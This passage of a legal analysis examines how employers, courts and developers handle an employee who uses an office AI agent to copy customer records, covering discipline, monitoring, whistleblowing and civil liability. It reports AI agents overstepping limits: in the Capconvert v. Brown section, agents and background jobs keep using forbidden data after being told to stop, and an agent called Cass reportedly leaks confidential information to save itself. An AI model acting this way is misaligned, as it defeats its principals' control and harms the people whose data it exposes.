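At the interview, Dana should hear the specific allegation and have time to answer it. "Tell us about this session" is a better opening than "Why did you steal the database?" UK workers may bring a colleague or union representative to a disciplinary meeting, but they have no automatic right to bring one to an earlier investigatory meeting. In the United States, a unionised employee can ask for a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) describes a credit union that proved an employee had claimed false mileage, but had ignored her two requests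 for a representative and decided to dismiss her before the meeting. The arbitrator therefore upheld part of her grievance.

Lying at this stage can worsen the employee's position. Law At Work's *Unfair and unlawful dismissal or gross misconduct?* (2026) describes a Jersey case in which the tribunal upheld the dismissal of an employee who had shared confidential information with a third party and then given misleading accounts of it.

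The decision-maker should then go through the investigators' rival explanations and write down what evidence rules each one out. The Acas code requires different people to investigate and to decide, where practicable. When an AI agent is involved, the employer should also give neither role to whoever set up the service account, because that person has an interest in blaming the user.

The sanction has to fit what the employer found. Bloomberg Law reports that Kaiser proved gross misconduct by a nurse, but the arbitrator substituted a lesser penalty because of mitigating circumstances. The sanction should also be consistent with past ones. If the company only warned a sales manager who sent himself a customer list last year, it will have to explain why Dana's case is worse.

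UK employers can dismiss without notice for gross misconduct, but the test for notice pay is stricter than the test for unfair dismissal. In a notice-pay claim, the tribunal decides for itself, on the balance of probabilities, whether the employee committed misconduct that serious. An employer whose belief was reasonable but wrong can therefore defeat an unfair dismissal claim and still owe notice pay. In *Mr J Wainwright v Asda Stores Ltd*, an employee whom Asda had dismissed without notice for misusing information won his notice-pay claim in the Employment Tribunal.

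A manager who took no part in the original decision should hear any appeal. An appeal can correct a mistake if new evidence has arrived, such as the developer's copy of the conversation.

The employer may report Dana to the police at any point and need not wait for the outcome before taking disciplinary action. Under the Acas code, a criminal charge is not normally a reason for discipline by itself, so the company should rely on its own findings. US public employers need to take particular care over the order of events because, under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors cannot use a statement that a public employee made under threat of dismissal. A badly planned interview can therefore damage a criminal case. Regulated firms may also have to report the dismissal. US securities firms, for example, generally have 30 days after a registered employee leaves to file a notice giving the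 reason.

### What an employer may read

Most of this evidence comes from monitoring. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, notes that Microsoft's compliance tools audit every interaction with its Copilot assistant and keep copies of prompts and answers that staff can search. He found no proven case of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into a company AI tool, so courts have had little chance to rule on it. They will probably start from cases about email and messaging.

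The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017). A Romanian company asked an engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customer enquiries and banned personal use of its computers. For just over a week it recorded his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to private life. They had not properly considered whether he knew in advance that the company might read his messages, how intrusive the monitoring was, what justified it, or whether a milder method would have worked. The judges also considered the consequences for the employee and the safeguards against abuse.

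These questions apply easily to prompts. The company has a strong reason to read the session in which the 14 tool calls occurred, but a much weaker one to read six months of Dana's conversations with the agent, some of which may concern her health. Investigators should start with the suspicious export and widen the search only if the evidence leads elsewhere.

Employers do not always have to warn the employee first. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras over supermarket tills because the employer reasonably suspected serious theft and filmed for only ten days. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting, and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* advises employers to review AI logs before the employee learns of the investigation. In Europe, such a review is much safer if the company has given staff a general notice that it records prompts.

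US federal law restricts intercepting communications and opening stored ones without authorisation, but it makes exceptions for consent and for the service provider. An employer that has given clear notice can therefore usually read prompts sent through its own AI account, even if prompts count as communications, as Pfefferkorn argues. It still may not access Dana's private account. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring when an employee is hired, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules. Federal labour law also protects most private-sector employees who organise over pay or conditions, so an employer that punished someone for using an agent to draft a petition about wages could face a claim.

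Under its acceptable-use policy, the software company GitLab may retrieve staff messages without prior notice if it has sufficient reason, but its security, personnel and legal departments should approve the investigation. This safeguard is useful because it stops a suspicious manager from browsing an employee's messages alone.

### When the copying may be whistleblowing

If the customer records showed that Dana's employer had been overcharging pensioners, and she had told the agent to collect the evidence, the log might look much the same as it would for a theft.

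UK law protects a worker who discloses information to a suitable recipient, such as the employer or the relevant regulator, if the worker reasonably believes that it tends to show wrongdoing and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Dismissing an employee for such a disclosure is automatically unfair, and the two-year qualifying period does not apply, as didlaw's *The cap on unfair dismissal compensation will be completely removed* notes. The protection covers the disclosure but not necessarily everything the worker did to prepare it. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure and then told the school. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in.

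A trainee at the English firm Sterling Lawyers lost on similar grounds. She had sent confidential client emails to a private address and reported the firm to its regulator. The tribunal found that her report had not caused the dismissal and treated the emails as a fundamental breach of contract, according to the Law Gazette. The judge still criticised the firm for not producing a proper investigation report, according to Legal Futures' *Law firm entitled to fire trainee who forwarded emails to private account*. An employer in that position needs good records to show that it dismissed the employee for the misconduct and not for the report. The UK Supreme Court held in *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019) that if a manager invents a reason to get rid of a whistleblower, the tribunal can identify the real reason even when the person who signed the dismissal letter was deceived.

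The EU's whistleblower directive goes further than *Bolton School* by protecting qualifying whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) gives immunity under trade-secrets law to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Other statutes protect particular kinds of reports, such as those about securities fraud, but courts differ on how many documents an employee may take.

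Investigators should ask whether Dana had raised a concern with anyone and whether the records she took matched it. Sending a regulator a sample of overcharged accounts looks like whistleblowing, but putting all 40,000 records in private storage a few days before joining a competitor does not.

### A model policy clause

Many employers already have rules that would cover Dana's conduct. GitLab's policy does not mention AI agents, but it bans intentionally accessing data without authorization and forwarding confidential documents to personal email, with penalties up to dismissal. Some universities address agents directly. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026, tells staff to treat an agent's actions as their own. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* bars staff from using agent features without express approval and requires a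 person to review each action before it happens.

The following clause starts from Vermont's principle but narrows it:

> You answer for what you instruct an AI agent to do as if you had done it yourself. A vague instruction does not excuse you if you could foresee its likely result. You may not use an agent to open, copy, send or delete data unless you are allowed to do so yourself, even if the agent can. If an agent does something you did not ask for and could not reasonably have expected, you do not answer for that act, but you must stop the agent and report the act at once. If a manager orders the task, the manager also answers for it, and you may ask the security team to check the order first without penalty. The company will limit what each agent can access and will take its own mistakes into account. Nothing here stops you from reporting suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, the police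 or a lawyer.

US employers should add the notice of immunity under section 1833(b). Quinn Emanuel notes that a company that omits it may be unable to recover extra damages and legal fees in a later trade-secrets claim.

Vermont's wording is hardest to defend when the agent does more than it was asked to do. The same guidance acknowledges that agents may behave unexpectedly, and Stanford University IT's *Responsible Agentic AI* warns that an agent can take actions its user did not intend. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) reports that an agent called Cass gave out confidential information in an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry. If Dana had asked for a legitimate backup and the agent had also deleted the originals, dismissing her for the deletion would punish her for bad luck. The model clause protects her unless she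 had reason to expect the deletion. Some employees will use this as an excuse, so the clause also covers vague instructions.

Cases involving excessive permissions are harder to decide. The clause forbids Dana to use the service account to get round her own limits, which is fair because she knew them. If a colleague innocently asks for "our largest customers" and gets records that are closed to him, he should report the problem when he notices it, and the employer should fix the account instead of disciplining him. The University of Minnesota gives part of this responsibility to its security team, which reviews an agent's access to data before use and again when the product changes, according to the university's *Artificial Intelligence*. An employer that skips such a review can still dismiss someone who steals records, but it has a much weaker case against someone who came across them by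 accident.

A junior analyst may fear for her job if she refuses a manager's order, and US arbitrators generally expect unionised employees to obey first and complain later, unless the order is unsafe or plainly illegal. Dismissing her for an export that looked like ordinary work would be unfair, and worse if the employer kept the manager. But if the manager said, "Copy the database before we both leave for the competitor", she could not reasonably think the order was legitimate. The clause does not make obedience a complete defence, so the employer still has to ask what she understood.

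### A scale from carelessness to theft

Employers need to distinguish these cases before choosing a penalty. The grades below are suggested, and the usual responses can change depending on the sensitivity of the data and the employee's record.

| Grade | Example | Evidence needed | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent copies more than the employee asked for, or nobody has explained the rule. | The prompt asks for a legitimate job, and the employee had no reason to expect the result. | Training or a repair to the agent, without discipline |
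| Careless use | An employee approves an export without reading the destination. | A clear rule or warning, and proof that the employee could easily have followed it | Informal advice or a written warning |
| Knowing shortcut | An employee puts customer data into a banned AI tool to finish a report on time. | Proof that the employee knew of the ban, along with evidence of a work purpose | Final written warning, or dismissal if the data is very sensitive |
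| Deliberate snooping | An employee has the agent open a neighbour's account out of curiosity. | Proof that the employee chose the record and knew it was closed to them | Final written warning or dismissal |
| Deliberate theft or destruction | An employee sends the customer database to private storage for use in a new job. | Proof linking the person to the instruction, and evidence of a purpose against the employer's interests | Dismissal without notice, and usually a report to the police |

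On the facts in the Beijing judgment, Ms Wu made at most an honest mistake, but employees can lose their jobs even when they meant no harm. *Employee responsible for ‘non-malicious’ data breach loses unfair dismissal case* (Tse, 2026) reports that Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld Vickie McKenney's dismissal for serious misconduct over a "non-malicious" data breach. In Russia, a manager who uploaded trade secrets to the chatbot DeepSeek and forwarded them to her personal email lost her case (РБК, *Руководителя уволили за использование DeepSeek. С чем не стоит идти к ИИ*, 2026). Sending the secrets to herself made it harder to present the upload as an attempt to work faster.

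Dana belongs in the top grade. Her prompt asked for all 40,000 records, the destination was her own storage, and someone opened the files from her home that evening. The 8,000 records she already had access to also count, because the employer is judging her disloyalty, not whether she broke into a computer. Even without the prompt, a reasonable employer could infer her purpose from the other evidence and her new job. A genuine message from her manager ordering a backup to that account could move her to the bottom of the scale.

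The company must also be careful about which grade it puts in the dismissal letter. In 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered the case of Elizabeth Chand, whom a mobile-phone company had dismissed over four incidents it regarded as fraud. The first tribunal found no reasonable basis for believing any of them was fraud, but upheld the dismissal because one was a serious breach of policy. Employment Cases Update's *Chand v EE Ltd [2026] EAT 17* (2026) explains that the appeal judges reversed that decision because a tribunal must examine the employer's actual reason, not a better one it could have given. If Dana's employer would have dismissed her just for sending customer data to private storage, the letter should state that as a separate finding. Otherwise the dismissal may depend on proving that she meant to give the records to the competitor.

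## Civil liability of the insider and the employer

Dismissing Dana does not recover the $90,000 her employer has spent on the breach or the $600,000 its customers have lost, so both will look for someone to sue. Because Dana was the employer's legal agent, the employer can sue her for betraying it, but the customers may also try to hold the employer liable for what she did. If the software were a legal agent too, the employer might also be liable for what the software did.

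### Why the software is not a legal agent

Section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency makes agency depend on consent, control and action on another's behalf. Dana's job has all three, because she accepted it, her manager can tell her how to do it, and she sells for the company's benefit.

The company's AI agent seems close to being a legal agent, because it works for the company, which controls it through its settings. But it does not meet the consent requirement, because a legal agent who consents takes on duties, and software can owe none, as DeMott argued. Section 1.04 limits "person" to individuals, organisations and other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Comment e to that section, which Kolt quotes, concludes: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

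The words "at present" leave room for change. Kolt also notes that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that disagrees. In 1997 John Fischer argued that if a business uses a computer just as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer points out that agency law already deals with agents who use their own judgment and even disobey, so unpredictable behaviour is no reason to exclude software. Scherer's point about control is fair, but it does not explain how a program could consent to anything or pay damages.

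If the software were treated as a legal agent, customers could argue that the company was liable for the copying without any fault of its own, because fetching records for staff is the software's assigned work. Dana could argue that the company's own legal agent had given her permission. Both arguments fail if the software is an instrument. Even then, the company may be responsible for information the software gives people, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discount.

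### Borrowing agency rules anyway

Kolt thinks agency law is useful even where it does not apply. He combines it with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for them. Four of these problems carry over to AI agents: the agent has information that the principal lacks, its instructions leave it discretion, it may not serve the principal's interests, and it may pass work on to others. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platforms are acceptable and when the agent should come back for approval. Courts have long filled such gaps for human agents by asking what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. A developer could build an office agent to apply the same test, so that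 it would not assume one analyst's request was what the company wanted.

Desai and Riedl also borrow from agency law only by analogy, but they look to engineering for solutions, treating the law as a specification of harms to avoid. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. A human assistant can open a filing cabinet despite being told not to, but a database that checks the user's own permissions through its API does not return the record. Such a check would have kept the other 32,000 records from Dana, though it would not have protected the 8,000 she was allowed to read. For problems of that kind, Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to take account of loyalty and conflicts of interest, which they find missing from computer science's theory of agents.

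Kolt concedes that the usual ways of keeping legal agents honest may work badly on software. A bonus may not change how a program pursues its goal, it is unclear how anyone would penalise it, and it may work too fast for people to monitor. Desai and Riedl object that he concentrates on harm to principals and neglects third parties, whom agency law also protects. The objection is slightly unfair, since Kolt wants AI agents to serve wider social interests as well as their users, but third parties do matter here because Dana's customers bore most of the loss.

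The more serious objection is to applying agency law directly. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, observes that a principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority. Agency rules could therefore release the people behind an AI agent from liability just when it had escaped their control. Desai and Riedl similarly worry that software with legal personhood would become a liability shield. They are right to worry, and a court need not take that risk in a directed breach, because the human who directed the AI agent is already a legal agent.

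### What Dana owes her employer

A breach of contract is usually the easiest claim to prove, since the employer need not show that Dana meant any harm, but it depends on the contract's wording. In *Lothamer v. Kimmel*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan quoted an employment agreement that forbade the employee to disclose confidential information to any person, "either directly or indirectly", and required him to return it within two weeks of leaving. "Indirectly" would easily cover a disclosure made through an AI agent. But Dana sent the records to her own storage, which is not obviously disclosure to another person. Under those two clauses alone, her clearest breach might come two weeks after she left, if she still had the records. The employer would have an earlier claim if the contract also forbade copying.

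Quinn Emanuel reports that some employers have added clauses covering personal AI accounts, the export of an AI tool's memory, and disclosure to the employer of which AI tools staff use. The firm says these clauses can later serve as evidence that a breach was wilful.

The duty of loyalty applies even if the contract is badly drafted. Under section 8.05 of the Restatement, a legal agent may not use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or someone else's. Dana could look for a new job and make some preparations to compete with her employer while she still worked there, but she could not take the customer database with her. A court can order a disloyal employee to hand over any resulting profit, and courts in some states, notably New York, may also make her forfeit pay earned while she was disloyal. In England, employees owe a similar implied duty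 of fidelity, though stricter fiduciary duties generally fall on directors and some senior staff.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives the employer a further claim if the records qualify as trade secrets. Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as breaching a duty to keep it secret, so the employer can sue before the competitor uses the list. This claim also avoids the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act dispute over the service account's permissions, because Dana could acquire a secret improperly even through access the company had left open.

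The court can award actual loss and any unjust enrichment that the loss figure does not already cover. If the misappropriation was "willful and malicious", it can add up to twice that amount and order the defendant to pay legal fees. If it accepted the whole $90,000 as actual loss, it could add up to $180,000, for a total of $270,000 before fees. Dana's exchange with the agent could then add more to the award than any other document in the case, as evidence of willfulness and malice. Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, alleges that a former engineer used a Claude account the company paid for to plan his move to a rival. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports the company's claim that he ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. If Dorsia proves that, he will struggle to present the taking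 as an oversight.

Employers often bring these claims together. In *Implicit Conversions, Inc. v. Stine* (N.D. Cal. 2024), a company sued its dismissed technology chief for misappropriation, computer fraud and breach of contract after he downloaded thousands of files and deleted others. He did not contest the downloads but insisted that he had a right to make them. An employer cannot recover the same $90,000 more than once, and in many states the trade-secrets statute displaces non-contract claims based on the same taking, which may include the loyalty claim.

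### *Capconvert v. Brown*

Stopping the insider from using the data is often more urgent than recovering damages. Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl, in federal court in northern California. It alleges that Brown secretly built Signyl as a competitor while still employed at Capconvert and used Capconvert's trade secrets to develop Signyl's machine-learning models. No court has decided those allegations at trial.

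Soon after suing, Capconvert won a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can consider the matter properly. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the order barred the defendants from using Capconvert's information and from using any bot or AI agent "developed, trained, or prompted" with that information or with reference to it.

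On 26 May 2026 the court granted a preliminary injunction. According to Bloomberg Law, it found that Capconvert was likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without an order, and that fairness between the parties and the public interest both favoured one. The court thought harm was likely even though Signyl was only a couple of months old and had not yet taken any business from Capconvert. Capconvert had also sued for false advertising. Signyl advertised more than 200 brands on its website when it had no clients, and the court called many of the site's claims "plainly false".

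The record also contained a document that Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer’s trade secrets* (2026) describes as apparently a prompt to an AI agent. According to the document, the agent had broken its most important rule on 26 February and had "nearly destroyed Ben's career". The document's stated purpose was to tell any agent Brown worked with not to open Capconvert's files. Another bot allegedly "disputed" that any such access had occurred, but its denial has little value without logs to support it. The prompt helps Brown because it suggests that he had tried to keep his agents out, but it also reads like an admission that one of them had got in.

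Capconvert then asked the court to order the defendants to explain why it should not hold them in contempt of the restraining order. Its expert stated that the AI assistants used to develop Signyl's models had kept their access to Capconvert's information after the order. Brown admitted that his agents had continued to use the information but said that he himself had not. He said he had told the agent "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (its scheduled jobs), and that the residual activity came from a background process that was still running.

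On 28 July a magistrate judge rejected that defence. The order forbade Brown to use any bot that had been built or prompted with Capconvert's data, so it was his job to stop using such bots, and he hadn't. The judge wrote that the distinction between his own conduct and his agents' conduct "rings hollow". Brown also pleaded that he was "merely a lay person". The judge replied that Brown could not offer a technical account of how he had complied while admitting he had no technical expertise. Nothing in the record suggested that he had asked an expert whether his method would work.

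Faegre Drinker concludes that federal courts may treat an agent's continuing use of information as the party's own use, even after the party has told it to stop. That is a sound warning for anyone subject to a court order, but the ruling depends on the wording of this particular order. The order required Brown to stop using the bots altogether, so telling them to stop could not satisfy it if they carried on. The judge did not have to decide whether a person is responsible for everything an AI agent does in ordinary life.

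In July, the judge found that the defendants had violated the restraining order, and also ordered them to show cause why they should not be held in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices. This was not a final finding of contempt. Magistrate judges generally have to refer contempt to a district judge, and no final contempt ruling appears to have been reported. Buchalter's *Franchise Frontlines* (2025), on an unrelated franchise dispute, says that a contempt ruling requires clear and convincing evidence that a valid order existed, that the defendants knew of it and that they disobeyed it. Brown's admission is strong evidence of disobedience.

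Capconvert's lawyers strengthened the order by naming bots in it. On 30 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide, in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), whether a court may hold a party in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when its text does not mention the conduct. If the Court says no, an order that told Dana only to "stop using the customer records" might not clearly reach an agent that kept working from a memory of them. Her employer should ask for an order that covers agents, their stored memory and their scheduled jobs. Dana would be wise to cut off the agent's credentials and have a technician confirm in writing that nothing is still running.

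### When an employer answers for its employee

If Dana cannot pay, the customers will turn to her employer. Vicarious liability does not require the employer to be at fault. The usual justifications are that the business profits from the employee's work, creates the risks that come with it, and can insure against them. The injured person must first show that the employee committed a civil wrong against them, such as an invasion of privacy.

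The employee must also have acted within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, this covers work assigned by the employer and conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an act within "an independent course of conduct" that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The section applies only where the employer controls how the person does the work, so an independent contractor usually falls outside it.

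Under section 7.07, the employer would probably not be vicariously liable, even though Dana used the company's agent at its office during working hours. She meant the copy to help her in her next job, not to serve any purpose of her employer's. If she had sent the same records to her own storage to finish a sales report at home, she would have been serving her employer, however carelessly, even if a thief had then broken into the account. The tool calls in the two cases could be identical, so the customers' claim may depend on what the prompt shows about her purpose.

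American courts do not all apply the test so strictly. In *Doe v. Guthrie Clinic* (2014), a nurse recognised a patient as her sister-in-law's boyfriend and revealed by text message that he was being treated for a sexually transmitted disease. New York's highest court refused to hold the clinic automatically liable for a disclosure outside the scope of her employment. In the same year, an Indiana appeals court reached the opposite result in *Walgreen Co. v. Hinchy*, where a pharmacist had looked up the prescriptions of a customer who had a child with the pharmacist's husband. The court let a jury find the chain vicariously liable, because looking up and handling prescription records was the pharmacist's daily work, and upheld an award of $1.44 million against her and the chain. Dana's customers would cite *Hinchy*, since handling customer records was her ordinary work. They would have more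 difficulty with the other 32,000 records, which had never been part of her job.

### *Morrisons* and the employee with a grudge

The leading British case on a leak by an insider is *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020. Andrew Skelton, a senior internal auditor at the supermarket chain, resented a warning for minor misconduct. In November 2013 the company asked him to pass payroll data for its entire workforce to its outside auditors. He did so but kept a copy. In January 2014, after setting up an account to frame a colleague, he put the details of nearly 100,000 employees on a public file-sharing website. In March, on the day the company announced its results, he sent the data anonymously to three newspapers. None published it, and one warned Morrisons.

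More than 9,000 current and former employees sued. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held Morrisons vicariously liable. They saw an unbroken chain of events between the task the company had given Skelton and the leak, and the Court of Appeal considered his motive irrelevant.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The test was whether the leak was so closely connected with what Skelton was authorized to do that a court could fairly treat it as done in the ordinary course of his employment. It was not enough that his job gave him the opportunity or that one event led to the next. His motive was highly material, and he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company. The court also held that data-protection legislation does not rule out vicarious liability, so an employer could still be liable on different facts.

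Dana's employer has an even stronger defence than Morrisons had, because Skelton's managers had told him to send the data to someone, whereas nobody had asked Dana to export anything. Although Dana acted for gain and Skelton out of spite, neither was doing the employer's business.

The result is harsh on the victims. Skelton's colleagues had no say in who handled their payroll data, and a prisoner serving eight years could not compensate thousands of people. The Court of Appeal answered that employers can insure against such losses. However, holding the company liable would have completed Skelton's revenge against it. That objection is weaker in Dana's case, because she harmed her employer only incidentally, but the Supreme Court's test does not depend on it.

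### The employer's own failures

An employer that escapes vicarious liability can still be liable for its own carelessness. Section 7.05 of the Restatement covers negligence in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent, and in *Guthrie* the New York court pointed to such claims as another option for patients. Dana's customers could most obviously base a claim on the over-broad service account and the lack of any block on sending records outside the company.

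The customers must first show that the company owed them a duty of care. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer that collects sensitive data from its staff and stores it on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. Criminals had stolen the data of about 62,000 employees, and the court did not accept that their crime excused the employer. Some other states do not recognise such a duty, or they apply the economic loss rule, under which a person who has suffered only financial loss generally cannot sue in negligence.

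If there is a duty, the court asks what a reasonable company would have done. One traditional approach, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The precaution is worth taking if

`B < P × L`

where B is its cost, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the resulting loss. Suppose that limiting the service account to each user's own permissions would have cost $4,800. It would have protected only the 32,000 records Dana could not open herself. If the loss divides evenly across the records, their share is 32,000/40,000 × $600,000, or $480,000. The change was worth making if the chance of a breach like this one exceeded 4,800/480,000, or 1%. A company with high staff turnover and no export limit would struggle to put the risk below that.

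Even with perfect permissions, Dana could have copied 8,000 records, so the service account did not cause the $120,000 of loss from those records. To recover that amount, customers would need to show a different failure, such as the lack of any control on bulk exports. The company would have a weak argument that Dana's crime broke the chain of causation, because permissions exist partly to prevent misuse by insiders.

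Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* describes court guidance on liability for rogue agents as uncertain and advises companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limits carefully. A company that found an over-broad account during such a review and left it alone would be in a worse position, at least in front of a jury, than one that had never noticed the problem. Skipping the review would not protect the company, however, because negligence also covers what a reasonable company would have found.

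Some statutes let people recover damages without proving a loss. California's privacy law lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each if a business's poor security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data, such as identity numbers or medical information. An ordinary list of names and orders would not qualify. If all 40,000 records held qualifying data and belonged to different Californians, the total would be about $4 million to $32 million, far more than the customers lost.

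In the UK and the EU, people can claim compensation from a controller whose breach of data-protection law caused them damage, including distress. Such a claim against Morrisons failed. The trial judge found that the company had no organised system for deleting payroll data held temporarily outside its secure store, but that a better system would not have prevented the leak. Dana's employer could not make that argument about the 32,000 records. EU law may be stricter. In *GP v juris* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed instructions. That case was about unwanted advertising, so an employer could argue that the ruling does not extend to deliberate theft.

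If the company pays its customers, it can try to recover the money from Dana. Whether it can also recover some of it from the developer is a separate question.

### Whose knowledge counts

At 16:00 Dana knew that the records were leaving, so in one sense the company knew too. Section 5.03 of the Restatement generally imputes to a principal what its legal agent knows, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The rule stops a business from disclaiming knowledge of a problem because only junior staff knew about it. If a salesperson learns that customer records are exposed and tells nobody, the company usually cannot claim that it didn't know.

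The adverse-interest exception in section 5.04 covers a legal agent who acts against the principal, intending to serve only the agent's own purposes or another person's. Such an agent can't be expected to report the wrongdoing to the principal. Dana's knowledge should therefore not count as her employer's, and a customer could not argue from it alone that the company had known about the breach since 16:00 and kept quiet.

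The word "solely" limits the exception, because a manager who steals a rival's data partly to raise the company's own sales is not acting adversely to the company. The agent's knowledge also counts against the company if the company knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did, or if this is necessary to protect someone who dealt with the company in good faith. If Dana renewed a customer's contract on her last day and assured the customer that the company knew of no breach, the customer could argue that her knowledge binds the company in that transaction.

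Imputation is a greater risk for the competitor. If Dana starts work there and uses the list to call customers, she is doing her new employer's business. Her knowledge that the list was stolen is material to that work, so a court could impute it to the competitor, which could also be vicariously liable for the calls. The old employer would still have to prove that she used the list this way. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal court dismissed xAI's trade-secrets claims against OpenAI over former xAI staff, with permission to amend, because xAI had not alleged enough facts to make OpenAI directly or indirectly liable. A customer list is easier to trace than a file that may have influenced an AI model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a case nearly identical to Dana's, in which an employee leaves with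 a customer list and six months later the competitor is calling the customers.

The AI agent also had relevant information. In the version of the case where it warned Dana that 32,000 records were outside her access, the warning was in the company's log from 16:13. Section 5.03 does not impute this information to the company, because the software is not a legal agent. But under section 1.04, a person also has notice of a fact they should know to fulfil a duty to someone else. If the company owed its customers a duty to watch for large exports, a court could find that it should have known this information from its log that afternoon, even though nobody had read the log.

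## Liability of the company that built the AI agent

If Dana has no money and her employer denies that it was careless, the customers will seek compensation from the developer, which may be richer than both. The developer did not choose the records or set the service account's permissions. In its advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat an agent that someone deliberately uses for hacking as that person's tool, so using the agent would not break the chain of intent. Dana would remain responsible, but a court can hold several parties liable for one loss. To hold the developer liable, the customers need to find a fault in the software or in how the developer supplied it.

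### Negligence

The customers would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their loss. California's duty of care is broad by default. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee cites the general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

Courts often narrow that duty when a stranger's crime comes between the manufacturer and the victim. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the manufacturers had no control over the criminals and there were so many possible claimants. The economic loss rule is another obstacle. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost only income because of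 a nearby gas leak. The customers lost money and never dealt with the developer, so their claim would probably fail at this stage.

If a court did find a duty, the customers could easily show that the misuse was foreseeable, because every developer of office software knows that some employees steal data. They would also have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. The best candidate is a default setting that checks each user's own permissions. If the developer supplied that check and the employer switched it off, the employer is at fault. The customers have a much better case against the developer if the agent could run only under a service account with access to everything.

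Liability also requires that the precaution would have prevented at least some of the loss. As in the claim against the employer, the lack of a permission check could account for at most $480,000 of the loss.

Dana's crime does not automatically break the chain of causation for the developer, just as it does not for her employer. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it created the risk of such a crime. A developer that carelessly omitted permission checks therefore could not avoid liability merely because Dana was dishonest.

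The agent's silence adds little to the customers' case, because Dana's request looked like an ordinary export. Her lie about a board-approved backup helps the developer if the software could not check it, but less if the agent would accept any excuse for skipping a control. The customers' case is strongest if the agent warned her and then complied, though the developer could reply that the employer had chosen to let users override warnings.

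The customers cannot avoid these difficulties by suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because section 1030(g), which allows civil claims, excludes claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

### Product liability

In most US states, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof of negligence, although the tests for defective designs and inadequate warnings often resemble a negligence test. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let her product liability claim against the chatbot's developer proceed. The ruling was preliminary, and the judge allowed the claim only for alleged defects in the app itself, not for the ideas it expressed.

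Dana's customers have a different problem, because product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and they suffered neither. A claim would be more plausible if the agent had destroyed a customer's own files, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

In a design claim, an agent that complies without warning is defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have checked the request. Dana's lie does not necessarily defeat the claim, because manufacturers must consider foreseeable misuse. If the agent warns and then complies, the customers can point to an obvious alternative design, in which the agent stops and asks a manager. The warning would not defeat a failure-to-warn claim, because it went to the thief rather than the employer, who needed to know that a service account would let staff get past their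 own limits.

### Aiding and abetting

The customers could instead allege that the developer knowingly helped Dana. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) makes this claim very hard to win. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal terrorism statute, because the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the family's claim because aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had merely provided a service open to everyone and failed to remove the terrorists from it.

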